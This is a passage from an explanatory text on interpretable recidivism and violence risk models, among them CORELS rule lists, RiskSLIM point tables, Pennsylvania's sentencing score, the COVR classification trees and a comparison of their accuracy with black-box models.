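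Checking every possible tree is practical only for the smallest trees. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) coded the records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994 as 48 yes-or-no facts about each person. These facts allow about 475 billion trees that use three facts to classify each person (48 × 47² × 46⁴). CART would test 326 splits and return one of these trees.

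Later methods search many more candidates but rule out most of them without checking each one. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) builds rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules read from the top until one fits. It looks for the list with the lowest total when the share of people mislabeled is added to a fixed penalty for each rule. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the program has found a list with three rules and 26% errors, for a total of 0.29. It can discard every list with 29 or more rules, because the penalties alone come to at least 0.29. If the opening rules of a list already mislabel 29% of people, it can also discard every list that begins with those rules. Once the program has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that none has a lower total than the best one it found.

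For the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that this took less than a minute. The result predicts whether someone will have an arrest within two years:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, for a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, for a person with more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

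According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County and has similar rates of both kinds of error, though it uses only three facts.

"Optimal" means only that no other list scores better on these records, so the rules may still not make sense. For example, a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences fits none of the first three rules, so the list predicts no arrest. The prediction changes to arrest when she turns 21 and back to no arrest when she turns 24. Recidivism generally falls with age, so a criminologist would expect her to be at least as risky at 20 as at 21. Presumably the data included few such women, and the penalty for adding a rule to cover them would have outweighed the reduction in errors.

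Searching whole trees takes more computation than searching lists. GOSDT, which Jimmy Lin and colleagues published in 2020, reduces the computation by storing partial answers. People under 25 with five or more arrests are the same group whichever question comes first, so the program solves that part of the problem only once. SPLIT, which Varun Babbar and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and leaves the last questions to a greedy method, since a poor choice there affects few people. It runs far faster but does not prove that its tree is the best possible.

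A better search for a decision tree does not always improve predictions. Rudin mentions commercial software from 2017 that used optimisation to build trees and, according to reports she cites, often did no better than CART. For a court, the main benefit of a better search may be a shorter tree.

### Adding up points

Wang and colleagues built a point table for Broward County that estimates the risk of a new charge within two years. It has three rows:

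| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanor charges | 1 |
| A charge within the last three years | 1 |

The total becomes a risk through the formula 1 / (1 + exp(2 − score)), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. With a score of 1 the power is 1, so the risk is 1 / 3.718, or about 27%. There are only four possible scores, so a court can print the answers under the table and forget the formula:

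| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a new charge | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A 28-year-old who had a charge last year and has two prior misdemeanor charges scores 2 points, which corresponds to a 50% risk of a new charge. Each point multiplies the odds (the chance of a new charge divided by the chance of none) by 2.7. The first point raises the risk by 15 percentage points, and the second and third raise it by 23 each.

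The table for Kentucky uses the same formula, but all three of its rows are about prior arrests. A person gets one point for having at least two, another for at least three and another for at least five. These steps let the predicted risk rise unevenly, which a single weight per arrest could not do. The table does not include age, so a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same number of prior arrests get the same predicted risk.

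### Choosing the points

Burgess's 1928 system gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", which shows that a simple table can contain a lot of prejudice. Later developers mostly used logistic regression, then adjusted and rounded its decimal weights by hand. Zeng and colleagues cite a score that Sharad Goel and colleagues made this way to help the New York Police Department with stop-and-frisk searches.

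Rounding weights to whole numbers can distort a model. Suppose three factors have weights of 0.4 each and a fourth has a weight of 1.6. A person with only the three small factors should score 1.2, not far below the 1.6 of a person with only the large one. After rounding, the small factors are worth 0 points each and the large one is worth 2, so the two people score 0 and 2. The developer could reduce this distortion by multiplying all the weights by ten before rounding, but the table would then contain numbers like 4 and 16, which are harder to add.

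SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Models), the method that Zeng and colleagues used, avoids this by choosing whole-number points from the start. It looks for the table that makes the fewest errors, with a penalty for each row, and gives a yes-or-no prediction. The developer can also set conditions, such as having the program find the table that catches the most reoffenders while keeping the false positive rate at or below 30%. An agency that does this has to say in advance what false positive rate it will accept. Zeng and colleagues complain that users of ordinary tools pick arbitrary cut-offs, such as 30% for low risk and 60% for medium, and then find it hard to tell how often the resulting categories are wrong.

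RiskSLIM, which produced the Broward and Kentucky tables, estimates a risk instead of giving a yes or no. In Rudin's account, each factor can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10. With 48 factors, the number of possible tables has 64 digits, so RiskSLIM also needs a clever search. It uses the logistic loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened, instead of counting errors, because a risk of 73% is neither right nor wrong for one person. If a person with a predicted risk of 73% reoffends, the loss is 0.31, and if the person does not, it is 1.31. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so the search favours tables whose risks are close to the rates in the records.

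### Combinations, extra facts and wrong directions

A tree can handle combinations of facts because each branch can have its own questions. In the example above, age matters only for people with five or more arrests. A point table normally gives a fact the same points for everybody. A table for the invented supervision data would give no points for a long record or for supervision, because neither is related to new arrests on its own.

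A developer can avoid this problem by giving a combination of factors its own row. The PSA does so for violence. A sample report in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to the tool, has a separate line for people aged 20 or younger whose current offence is violent. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains that the PSA adds up the weights for violence and flags the defendant if the total is at least 4. The extra row makes the table only slightly harder to read, but somebody has to think of the combination or give the program a list of combinations to consider.

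Tables are easier to adjust than trees when a judge knows something that the model leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge might subtract three points for drug treatment, to offset four points for past drug arrests. In the Broward table, subtracting one point lowers a 50% risk to 27%, so the judge can at least see how much the adjustment changes the risk. A tree has no obvious place for the extra fact. The judge would have to pretend that the defendant belonged on another branch, for instance that a 27-year-old in drug treatment was over 30.

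The designer of a point table can also easily prevent a factor from counting in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues let the program use age only in the form "this age or younger" and criminal history only in the form "this many or more". If no row has negative points, nobody can gain points by getting older or lose them by being charged again. Zeng and colleagues note that SLIM's search can be constrained in this way. A table made under these rules could not rate a woman as riskier at 21 than at 20, as the CORELS list does. Some tree-building methods can include a similar rule, but standard CART does not. A small cluster of unusual cases may therefore be enough to produce a branch on which more arrests lower the predicted risk.

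### Where readability breaks down

The models so far are easy to read mainly because they are small. A full tree with ten questions in a row has 1,024 leaves. Wang and colleagues had usable records for 1,954 people in Broward County, which would leave about two people per leaf. The officer's reason for a prediction would then be that a couple of similar people had reoffended. Even a single path through the tree has ten conditions, and Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep between five and nine things in mind at once.

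Some of the conditions on a long path may be redundant. A path might test whether a man has more than two arrests, then whether he is under 40, then whether he has more than four arrests. If he has more than four, the first condition is redundant, but it stays on the printout and makes the reason seem stronger than it is. Rule lists have the opposite problem, because some of their conditions are hidden. The third rule in the CORELS list mentions only having more than three prior offences, but it applies only to people who did not match the first two rules. A defendant who asks why the prediction was "no arrest" has to be told that none of the three rules applied.

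Trees can also be unstable. Suppose that in the first example, asking whether a person's first arrest came before 18 had separated people almost as well as asking about five or more prior arrests. Of the 80 people first arrested before 18, 51 had a new arrest, compared with 29 of the other 120. A clerk then discovers that two people recorded as having a new arrest did not have one. Both had long arrest histories and were adults at their first arrest. With their records corrected, age at first arrest separates people better, so the program uses it as the first question and may choose different questions all the way down. After corrections to only two of 200 records, the officer would see a different reason for the predictions about many people whose own records had not changed.

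Point tables can be steadier, at least with plenty of data. Wang and colleagues ran RiskSLIM five times for each outcome in Kentucky, leaving out a different part of the records each time. All five tables were identical for drug and violent offences within two years, and four of the five were identical for each of the other two-year outcomes. But the Kentucky data had about 250,000 records and the five samples overlapped heavily, so the result does not show that a county with 2,000 records would get the same table twice.

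One remedy for instability is to combine many trees, which can even out the chance errors of any single tree. A random forest builds each tree from a different random sample of the records and averages their predictions. Boosting builds trees one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. With either method, the prediction no longer comes from one path that a reader can follow; HART, for example, combines 509 trees. Wang and colleagues treat both kinds of model as black boxes because a reader cannot work out what each fact contributes or how the facts interact.

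Point tables can become unwieldy too. Additive Stumps, another model in the Kentucky study, used 28 steps based on 14 facts, and Wang and colleagues present it as graphs because it is too long to serve as a scoring table. The federal prison tool PATTERN is closer to what staff use in practice. On the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *male pattern form*, the points for age in the general score fall by 7 with each age band, from 35 for a man under 26 to none for a man over 60. The addition is easy, but its consequences are less obvious. For example, a 25-year-old with the lowest level of criminal history gets 35 points from the rows for age and criminal history together, while a 61-year-old with the second-highest level gets 32.

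### The Pennsylvania score

A point table that gives heavy weight to age can rule out a low-risk result regardless of a person's record. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania courts have had a public point table, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years. Scores range from 0 to 18. A person under 21 gets 5 points for age and a person over 49 gets none (Pruss, *Ghosting the Machine*, 2023). The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) adds one point for being male and defines low risk as fewer than 5 points. A 20-year-old man therefore starts with 6 points and cannot be classed as low risk, even if he has no earlier convictions and his current offence is minor.

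Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, showed that the score can never place certain groups in the low-risk category. The 5 points for being under 21 are enough to rule it out for both men and women, and their examples also include men aged 21 to 25. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, overstate this finding when they write that the score predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history. Most young men will fall into the "typical" category, which runs from 5 to 11 points and covers about 78% of offenders. Only about a third of the people in the commission's data reoffended, so a "typical" score is hardly a prediction of reoffending.

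The tool recommends that the judge obtain more information about people with a low or high score, but not about those with a typical score. This information is usually a report on the defendant's background, which might support an alternative to prison. The judge will therefore get no such recommendation for a 20-year-old with a minor first offence, but would get one for a 50-year-old with the same record.

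One defence of the rule is that it may be accurate. Young people reoffend more often, and if first offenders under 21 reoffend clearly more often than the people the tool labels low risk, moving them into that group would make its label less reliable. The objection would then be moral, because nobody can change their age and many people think a court should treat youth as a reason for leniency.

Outside reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University recommended removing sex from the table, and the commission worked out the effects. Every man would lose a point, but the cut-offs would also fall by a point, so no man would change category. To let young men into the low-risk category, the commission would have had to reduce the points for age or raise the cut-off. Removing sex would also reduce the share of women in the low-risk category from 30.5% to 17.3%. The commission decided to keep the factor.

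Cheon and colleagues point out that the flaw went undetected even though the score was simple, many experts could examine it, and third parties audited it. People evidently don't check a score for such flaws just because they can read it, but the simple format made this flaw easy to establish once somebody looked. Lawless and colleagues used a program that held age and sex fixed, let every other factor take any possible value, and searched for groups that could never score below 5. This check required only the published points and no data on defendants, so they could not have run it on a secret formula.

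Even when a point table is public, the judge may not see the defendant's score. An early version of the Pennsylvania form showed the judge the score and how it compared with other people's. The commission removed both after objections to labelling defendants, and according to Pruss the judge now sees only the words "Additional Information" or "NA". The judge cannot tell from the form whether the risk is high or low, or whether the defendant's age determined the result.

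Other simple models have the same weakness. Cheon and colleagues trained their own models on records of 29,400 people from New York State and tested what would happen if defendants could clear their criminal history. For 17.3% of those whom one model expected to reoffend, clearing their record would almost never have changed the prediction, and the problem also appeared with logistic regression. The CORELS list goes further than the Pennsylvania score because its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. In the three-row Broward table, by contrast, youth adds one point, and a 20-year-old with no other points has a risk of 27%. All three models fit on a card, so a court choosing between them can ask whether it would be willing to read the rule aloud to the person it affects.

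## Decision trees built to follow clinical questioning

A psychiatrist assessing whether a patient may become violent usually chooses each question based on the patient's last answer, rather than following a fixed list. A patient who mentions an arrest for assault may next be asked about violent fantasies, while one who has never had trouble with the police may be asked about drinking or quarrels at home. In the late 1990s, American researchers including the sociologist Henry Steadman and the psychologist John Monahan built a decision tree to match this way of working, because each question in a tree also depends on the last answer.

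Research since the 1970s had suggested that statistical tools could improve forecasts of violence. But in *A classification tree approach to the development of actuarial violence risk assessment*, Steadman, Silver and colleagues (2000) reported that clinicians largely ignored the tools in daily practice. They attributed this to the way most tools worked. Clinicians had to ask everyone the same questions, give each answer a fixed weight and add up the results, so a violent fantasy counted the same whether a patient had no arrests or several.

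Another likely reason is that the tools took too long. In the group's own first tree, a psychopathy checklist separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than any other factor. Even its short version takes more than an hour, and the checklist's author recommended three days of training, as Monahan, Steadman and colleagues (2000) explain in *Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk*. Using the checklist in a tree instead of a sum does not make it any quicker to complete, so the group built a second tree without it.

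### How much a tool leaves to the clinician

Since the psychologist Paul Meehl drew the distinction in 1954, researchers have usually divided risk assessment into clinical assessment, where a professional relies on experience, and actuarial assessment, where a formula produces the answer. In *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, Skeem and Monahan (2011) instead place approaches on a scale, according to how many of four steps follow fixed rules: choosing the risk factors, scoring them, combining the scores and settling on a final estimate.

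| Approach | Example | Steps that follow fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided clinical judgement | An interview | None |
| Standard list of risk factors | A list in a psychiatry textbook | Choosing |
| Structured professional judgement | HCR-20 | Choosing, scoring |
| Formula with professional review | COVR, LSI-R | Choosing, scoring, combining |
| Formula alone | VRAG | All four |

With the HCR-20, a professional scores each factor 0, 1 or 2 but does not have to add up the scores. The tool allows the professional to call someone high risk because of a single factor. The VRAG, by contrast, is meant to replace professional judgement altogether with a formula. COVR, the software that grew out of the tree by Steadman and colleagues, falls between the two, because it does the calculation but leaves the last step to a clinician. The LSI-R, a point total that prison and probation services use,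 also falls between them. A tree therefore leaves no more room for judgement than a point total does.

Unaided judgement has the weakest evidence behind it. In a 1993 study, patients whom clinicians expected to be violent were more violent than others, but the clinicians' predictions included many false positives and false negatives. The structured tools differ little in accuracy. Skeem and Monahan cite an analysis of 28 studies in which nine tools, including the HCR-20, LSI-R and VRAG, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. They also describe an experiment in which researchers made four new tools by drawing the printed items of four existing ones at random from a coffee can. The new tools predicted as well as the originals. In *The evolution of violence risk assessment*, Monahan and Skeem (2014) again found little evidence that any one tool predicts better than another. The argument for a tree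 therefore depends mainly on whether people find it easier to use.

### Growing the tree

The data came from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed patients after they left psychiatric hospitals in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts. Monahan and colleagues analysed 939 patients aged 18 to 40. They counted a patient as violent if, during the first 20 weeks after discharge, he or she injured someone, committed a sexual assault, attacked someone with a weapon or made a threat with a weapon in hand. By this definition, 176 patients (18.7%) were violent.

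The first tree drew on 134 possible risk factors. For the clinical version, the researchers dropped 28 that hospital staff could not easily obtain, such as official arrest records and any questionnaire with more than 12 items. With the remaining 106 factors, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

The researchers chose the questions with CHAID (chi-squared automatic interaction detection). CART compares how mixed the resulting groups are, while CHAID uses a statistical test. For each factor, it calculates chi-square, which measures how far the records differ from what one would expect if the factor were unrelated to the outcome.

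The earlier example of 200 released prisoners, 80 of whom had a new arrest, shows the calculation. If prior arrests made no difference, 40% of the 80 people with five or more prior arrests would have had a new one, which is 32 people. In fact 52 did. The program squares the gap of 20 and divides it by 32, then does the same for the people in this group without a new arrest and for both outcomes in the other group:

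400/32 + 400/48 + 400/48 + 400/72 = 34.7

The same calculation for being under 25 gives 8.0. Both results are above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance with a yes-or-no factor. The program picks prior arrests because its result is more significant. Like CART, it then repeats the search within each part. It stops when no factor passes the test or when a split would create a group below a minimum size, which Monahan and colleagues set at 50 patients.

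An ordinary CHAID tree would stop here. Steadman and colleagues added another stage, which gives the Iterative Classification Tree its name. They pooled everyone whose group was neither clearly high risk nor clearly low risk and grew a new tree from those people alone. A factor that was of little use in the whole sample may separate the people who are left. In the clinical version, the first round classified 429 of the 939 patients, the second classified 167 of the remaining 510, and the third classified 86 of the remaining 343. The program could not classify any more groups after that, which left 257 patients unclassified.

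A clinician using this tree first asks how serious the patient's past arrests were. If one was for a violent crime, the clinician asks about recent violent fantasies. Patients who report them belong to a group in which 53% were violent. If the patient denies them, the clinician checks for a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Patients with that diagnosis belong to a group in which only 7% were violent. Two or three answers are enough to classify these patients. The explanation for a classification in the third round is much longer because it also includes the answers from the first two rounds, which were not enough to classify the patient.

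### Two cut-offs and the people between them

Many tools use a single cut-off to classify everyone as either high risk or not. Monahan and colleagues used two cut-offs. They called a group low risk if its rate of violence was less than half the average for all patients (below 9%) and high risk if it was more than twice the average (above 37%). They left everyone else unclassified.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total | Share violent |
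|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 22 | 456 | 478 | 5% |
| Unclassified | 62 | 195 | 257 | 24% |
| High risk | 92 | 112 | 204 | 45% |

The tree classified 72.6% of the patients. Monahan and colleagues assumed that no method could classify everyone, and that admitting this was more realistic than forcing the remaining patients into a category. A clinician who sees "unclassified" knows that the tree has little to add and that the decision has to rest on other information. A single cut-off would give the same patient a label that looked as well founded as anyone else's.

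However, the "unclassified" category combines four groups with different rates of violence, 11%, 19%, 28% and 34%. Patients in the last group were about three times as likely to be violent as those in the first, which a clinician would surely want to know. The boundary between unclassified and high risk is also not sharp, because the margins of error overlap. The margin was 23% to 46% for the 34% group, just below the cut-off, and 26% to 52% for one high-risk group with a rate of 39%.

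Choosing the cut-offs requires a value judgment, and Monahan and colleagues offered theirs only as an illustration. In *The Lack of Cross-Validation Can Lead to Inflated Results and Spurious Conclusions*, Bokhari and Hubert (2018) worked out what the higher cut-off implies. Of 100 people with a 37% risk, 37 will be violent, so calling them all high risk produces 63 false positives, while calling none of them high risk produces 37 false negatives. Treating these two results as equally bad means treating a missed violent person as about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm (63/37). Bokhari and Hubert object to assuming any such ratio unless public policy states one. Richard Berk, who builds forecasts for criminal justice agencies, has used a ratio as high as 20 to 1 in parole examples, because the agency was very worried about homicides that it could have prevented.

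### From one tree to ten

The trees with 134 and 106 factors had almost the same AUC, but they often classified individual patients differently, and the correlation between their classifications was only 0.52. The developers took this to mean that each tree had picked up something the other had missed. They also noticed that the first question in a tree has an especially large influence on a person's final classification.

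A single tree also risks overfitting, which means treating chance patterns in the records as rules. The risk grows with the number of factors the program can try. If none of the 106 factors were related to violence, about five would still pass a 5% significance test at the first split.

The developers therefore grew nine more trees, each starting with a different factor, such as a diagnosis of drug abuse, anger control or age. In *Multiple-Models Approach to Violence Risk Assessment Among People With Mental Disorder*, Banks, Robbins and colleagues (2004) showed how to combine several such models. A patient gets 1 point for each tree that classifies them as high risk, −1 for each that classifies them as low risk, and 0 for the rest. As in a random forest, the chance errors of single trees partly cancel out. The developers grouped the totals into five classes, whose rates of violence were 1%,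 8%, 26%, 56% and 76%, and the AUC rose to 0.88.

Ten such trees are too many to work through on paper, so the developers wrote a program called COVR (Classification of Violence Risk). *The Classification of Violence Risk* (2006) explains that the program guides a clinician through the patient's chart and a five- to ten-minute interview. It can use 40 factors but prompts the clinician only for those it needs, so the interview still adapts to the patient. It then prints the estimated risk, a margin of error and a list of the factors it used.

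The result is harder to explain than one from a single tree. A patient might be high risk in six trees, average in three and low in one, for a total of 5. The clinician cannot point to one path as the reason, and the list of factors does not show which answer, if different, would have put the patient in another class. COVR is much smaller than HART, but its developers also gave up a readable path in the hope of better predictions.

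### Tests on new patients

The developers tested COVR on patients in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania and published the results in 2005. They assessed 700 patients and followed 157 after discharge, 102 of them low risk and 55 high risk. From the original data, they expected 1% of the low-risk group and 64% of the high-risk group to be violent. The actual figures were 9% and 35%.

The developers reread the files and decided that their definition of violence had been too strict. One high-risk patient had got into a fistfight on the hospital grounds minutes after discharge, but nobody had recorded whether the other person was hurt. Under a slightly broader definition, eight more high-risk patients counted as violent, which raised the rate of violence in that group to 49%, while the low-risk rate stayed at 9%. The staff who recoded the cases did not know the patients' risk levels, but the developers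 acknowledged that changing a definition after seeing the results is not ideal.

They reported an AUC of 0.63, or 0.70 after the recoding. Counting the pairs from their published totals, with ties as half, gives 0.70 and 0.76. All of these are well below 0.88, even though the test left out the hardest cases, the patients at average risk. These were more than half of the 700 patients, and the developers did not have the money to follow them.

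Bokhari and Hubert trace the drop to the developers' decision to measure accuracy on the same patients they had used to grow the trees. The usual safeguard is cross-validation. A researcher divides the records into, for example, ten parts, builds the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Monahan and colleagues had decided against this because it "wastes information" that could help to build the model. Instead they drew 1,000 random samples from their data to estimate the margin of error for each group's rate. This does not measure how much the search through 106 factors had exaggerated the differences between groups.

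Testing a tree on the same patients used to build it can greatly exaggerate its accuracy. When Bokhari and Hubert let a tree keep splitting the MacArthur data down to single patients, it misclassified only 8 of the 939. It misclassified 29.6% of patients who were not used to build it, while predicting that nobody would be violent would have been wrong for only 18.7%. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.75 on patients it had not been trained on.

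Monahan has an ownership interest in COVR, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. Bokhari and Hubert list five studies of new patients, including the developers' own, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.77. In the British study with the lowest AUC, none of the patients COVR placed in its top two classes were later violent. COVR seems about as accurate as the other tools.

Small samples can still make decision trees look more accurate than they are. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) describes trees with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.92, based on data that included only 21 infections. The reviewers praise such trees because clinicians can follow them at the bedside, but warn that the published figures are probably far too high.

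### Why a clinician should review the result

The developers intended COVR to inform a clinician's decision. *The Classification of Violence Risk* recommends that the clinician responsible for the patient consider the estimate together with interviews, records and information from relatives. This review does not change the score, but it can change the decision. For example, if a patient with a low score makes a convincing threat against someone, the clinician should be more cautious than the score alone would warrant. A statistical model will usually miss such facts because they are rare.

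The developers admit that a clinician's review could make forecasts either better or worse. Skeem and Monahan warn that clinicians may treat too many cases as rare exceptions, and in 2011 they knew of little evidence on how much clinicians changed the estimates or why. Researchers have since studied the same problem in experiments on overrides in criminal justice.

Clinicians also have to deal with false answers. For example, a patient may deny taking drugs after testing positive for cocaine on admission. The developers advise the clinician to ask the patient about the contradiction, since the chart may contain another patient's laboratory slip. If the clinician still does not believe the patient, the developers recommend entering the answer as missing. COVR can give an estimate if at least five of its ten trees have no missing answers, which is one practical advantage over a single tree.

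### From psychiatric wards to criminal justice

Courts and prisons could adopt COVR's general method, in which questions depend on earlier answers and people the tool cannot classify get their own category, but they could not simply adopt its percentages. Its developers said that clinicians should use it only for patients about to leave acute psychiatric wards in the United States until there was evidence for other settings. The nearest evidence comes from two studies in forensic hospitals, which treat people who have come through the courts. COVR had an AUC of 0.73 in both, but the people studied were still psychiatric patients.

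Some branches would mislead a judge. Schizophrenia lowers the risk in the clinical tree because the comparison is with other psychiatric patients, whose problems include personality disorders and drug abuse. A judge can't tell from that branch whether a defendant with schizophrenia is more or less dangerous than one with no disorder.

The MacArthur researchers also predicted a different outcome. A recidivism tool usually predicts any new arrest or conviction over a few years, including for theft or drugs, while they looked only at violence over 20 weeks. But they measured violence better than most developers of recidivism tools can. They interviewed each patient and someone who knew the patient, usually a relative, and checked these accounts against arrest and hospital records. This let them count assaults that never led to an arrest.

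Patients could speak fairly freely in these interviews because a federal certificate kept most of what they said out of court. A suspect in a police station has no such protection and has a strong reason to deny having violent fantasies, so the question about them, which identified the most violent group in the clinical tree, would probably be of little use there.

### A tree for a Spanish juvenile court

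A better approach for a court is to grow a tree from its own records. Ortega-Campos, García-García and colleagues (2016) did this in *Identifying Risk and Protective Factors in Recidivist Juvenile Offenders* for 594 juveniles who faced charges in Almería, in southern Spain. A psychologist, a social worker and an educator at the court interview each juvenile to advise the judge, and the researchers took the risk factors from the resulting files. They counted a juvenile as a recidivist if the same court opened a new case within two years, as it did for 35.5% of them.

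They used exhaustive CHAID, a version that tries more ways of grouping the possible answers to each question. The first question is whether the juvenile has antisocial friends. Of those who did, 56.4% were recidivists. The rate rises along one path as follows:

- antisocial friends and aged 14 or 15 at the time of the offence: 69.7%
- also dropped out of school: 78.5%
- also has a relative with a criminal record: 96.7%

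For juveniles without antisocial friends, the second question is about how well the father supervises them rather than about age. Among those with adequate supervision who stayed in school and had committed the offence with other people, only 1.3% were recidivists. As in a clinical interview, staff would ask different juveniles about different parts of their lives.

The tree classified 73.2% of the juveniles correctly. Predicting no recidivism for any of them would have been right for 64.5%, so the tree improved accuracy by about nine percentage points. Ortega-Campos and colleagues do not report testing it on other juveniles. The highest recidivism rate, 96.7%, is the least reliable figure because the published percentages imply that the group had only about 30 members, 29 of whom were recidivists.

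The tree's question about age may partly reflect how the court keeps its records. Juveniles aged 16 or 17 had lower recidivism than younger ones, but many of them turned 18 during the two-year follow-up, and any later case went to an adult court whose files the researchers could not see. Someone who entered the study at 17 and stole a car at 18 would have counted as not reoffending. Ortega-Campos and colleagues acknowledge this, but a judge who saw only the tree could easily conclude that older teenagers are less likely to reoffend.

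Following Steadman and colleagues, they sorted the final groups into high risk (above 50%), medium risk (20% to 50%) and low risk (below 20%). But unlike Steadman's team, they gave everyone a level and did not tie the cut-offs to the average. With a cut-off of twice the average, or 71%, only the group of about 30 would have been high risk.

All the branches are public, so a reader can check the risk levels against them. One group, with no antisocial friends but with poor supervision and mental health problems, had a recidivism rate of 57.1%. That is above the cut-off for high risk, but the researchers did not include the group in their list of high-risk profiles.

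In *The Development and Validation of an Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool*, the Dutch researchers Assink, van der Put and Stams (2016) also used exhaustive CHAID, but they tested their tool more carefully, building it on 1,368 juveniles and testing it on 886 others. The tool estimates whether a juvenile who was involved in an offence, but not as a suspect, will later commit a first offence. It uses only police records, so officers do not need to interview anyone.

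### Whether early exits make a tree easier to use

The original argument for trees was that busy people would find them natural, but for a long time there was little direct evidence for this. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, tested part of the idea with 186 people, almost none of whom had been soldiers. They watched videos of vehicles approaching a military checkpoint and had to decide quickly whether each vehicle was hostile, using three facts, including whether it slowed down.

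Each participant learned one of three aids. The first was a tree with an exit after every question, so one answer was sometimes enough. The second was a complete tree that always required answers to all three questions. The third was a table that listed all eight combinations of answers. All three aids gave the same verdict for every vehicle, so any difference in results came from the format.

| | Tree with early exits | Complete tree | Table |
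|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate in applying the aid | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Average score when recalling it later | 98% | 91% | 82% |

People also spent less time studying feedback on their mistakes when they had the tree with early exits. The tree's advantage in error rate was fairly small, and the experiment used only three yes-or-no facts, far fewer than most risk tools use. For criminal justice, the main gap is that Keller and colleagues did not test a point table, which has one row for each factor. Their table had a row for every combination of answers. A custody officer might find adding up points as easy as following a short tree, or easier.

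## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

A model that officers find easy to use could still be a bad choice if it predicts much worse than a black box. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model by training them on the same records. The best interpretable model usually comes within one or two AUC points of the best black box. A point is 0.01 of AUC, so a model that leads by one point ranks one more pair in 100 correctly. The gap is often larger for short trees and three-row point tables, and in a study from Georgia every interpretable model was clearly less accurate than the best black box.

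### A tree found by evolution

In 2022, Ma and colleagues published a new way to build a single tree, EADTC (Evolutionary Algorithm Decision Tree for Crime prediction). CART never changes a question after adding it to the tree, whereas EADTC repeatedly revises whole trees. It starts with 100 random trees and measures what share of people each one labels correctly. It then picks pairs of trees as parents, favouring the more accurate ones. A tree that is 70% accurate is about one-sixth more likely to become a parent than one that is 60% accurate.

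The program makes a new tree by replacing a branch of one parent with the corresponding branch of the other. Occasionally it also makes a random change, such as altering a question from "five or more prior arrests" to "four or more", or replacing a whole branch with a final prediction. It stops after 4,000 rounds, or sooner if 200 rounds in a row bring no improvement.

This kind of search can find combinations that CART misses, such as the one in the invented data on supervision after release. A random tree that happened to split on both a person's record and supervision would predict well immediately, and the search would copy that branch into later trees. Unlike CORELS, EADTC cannot prove that its tree is the best possible, and a second run may produce a different tree.

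Ma and colleagues tested the method on 38,624 prisoners released in 15 states in 1994, and on people whom Pennsylvania released on parole between 2006 and 2008. The outcome was a new arrest within three years. Out of every 1,000 people, the models labelled this many correctly:

| Model | 15 states | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 688 | 769 |
| Logistic regression | 693 | 772 |
| EADTC | 697 | 776 |
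| Random forest | 701 | 786 |
| Boosted trees | 708 | 788 |

An agency that chose EADTC over boosted trees would mislabel 11 more people per 1,000 in the 15-state data and 12 more in the Pennsylvania data. If it chose CART instead, it would mislabel 20 more in the 15-state data and 19 more in Pennsylvania. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error, so the gap of four people per 1,000 between EADTC and the random forest in the 15-state data could be due to chance.

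About 59% of the prisoners in the 15-state data had a new arrest, so predicting an arrest for everybody would be right for about 590 people in 1,000. EADTC, a single tree, is right for 107 more and boosted trees for 118 more, so EADTC achieves about nine-tenths of the boosted trees' improvement. Both models are wrong about roughly 300 people in 1,000.

The evolutionary search added little accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression also beat CART on both datasets, and EADTC labelled only four more people per 1,000 correctly than logistic regression did. The tree may also be hard to read, since the depth limit of six still allows dozens of leaves. In Pennsylvania, one of its inputs was the total score from the LSI-R questionnaire, so the tree did not show all the reasoning behind a prediction.

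### Broward County and Kentucky

The 2020 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers more kinds of interpretable model. Besides CART, RiskSLIM and Additive Stumps, they tested the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). An EBM learns a separate curve for each factor and a few more for pairs of factors, then adds up the contributions. A judge can use a graph to see how much a defendant's age contributed, but there may be a graph for every factor in the data, so the model does not fit on a card.

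For outcomes over two years, the AUCs of the best interpretable model and the best black-box model differed by 0.3 to 1.7 points in Broward County and 0.7 to 0.9 points in Kentucky. Over six months, they differed by 0.2 to 2.6 points in Broward and 0.4 to 1.5 points in Kentucky. In Broward, the interpretable model had a higher AUC than the black box for property, felony and misdemeanour charges over two years.

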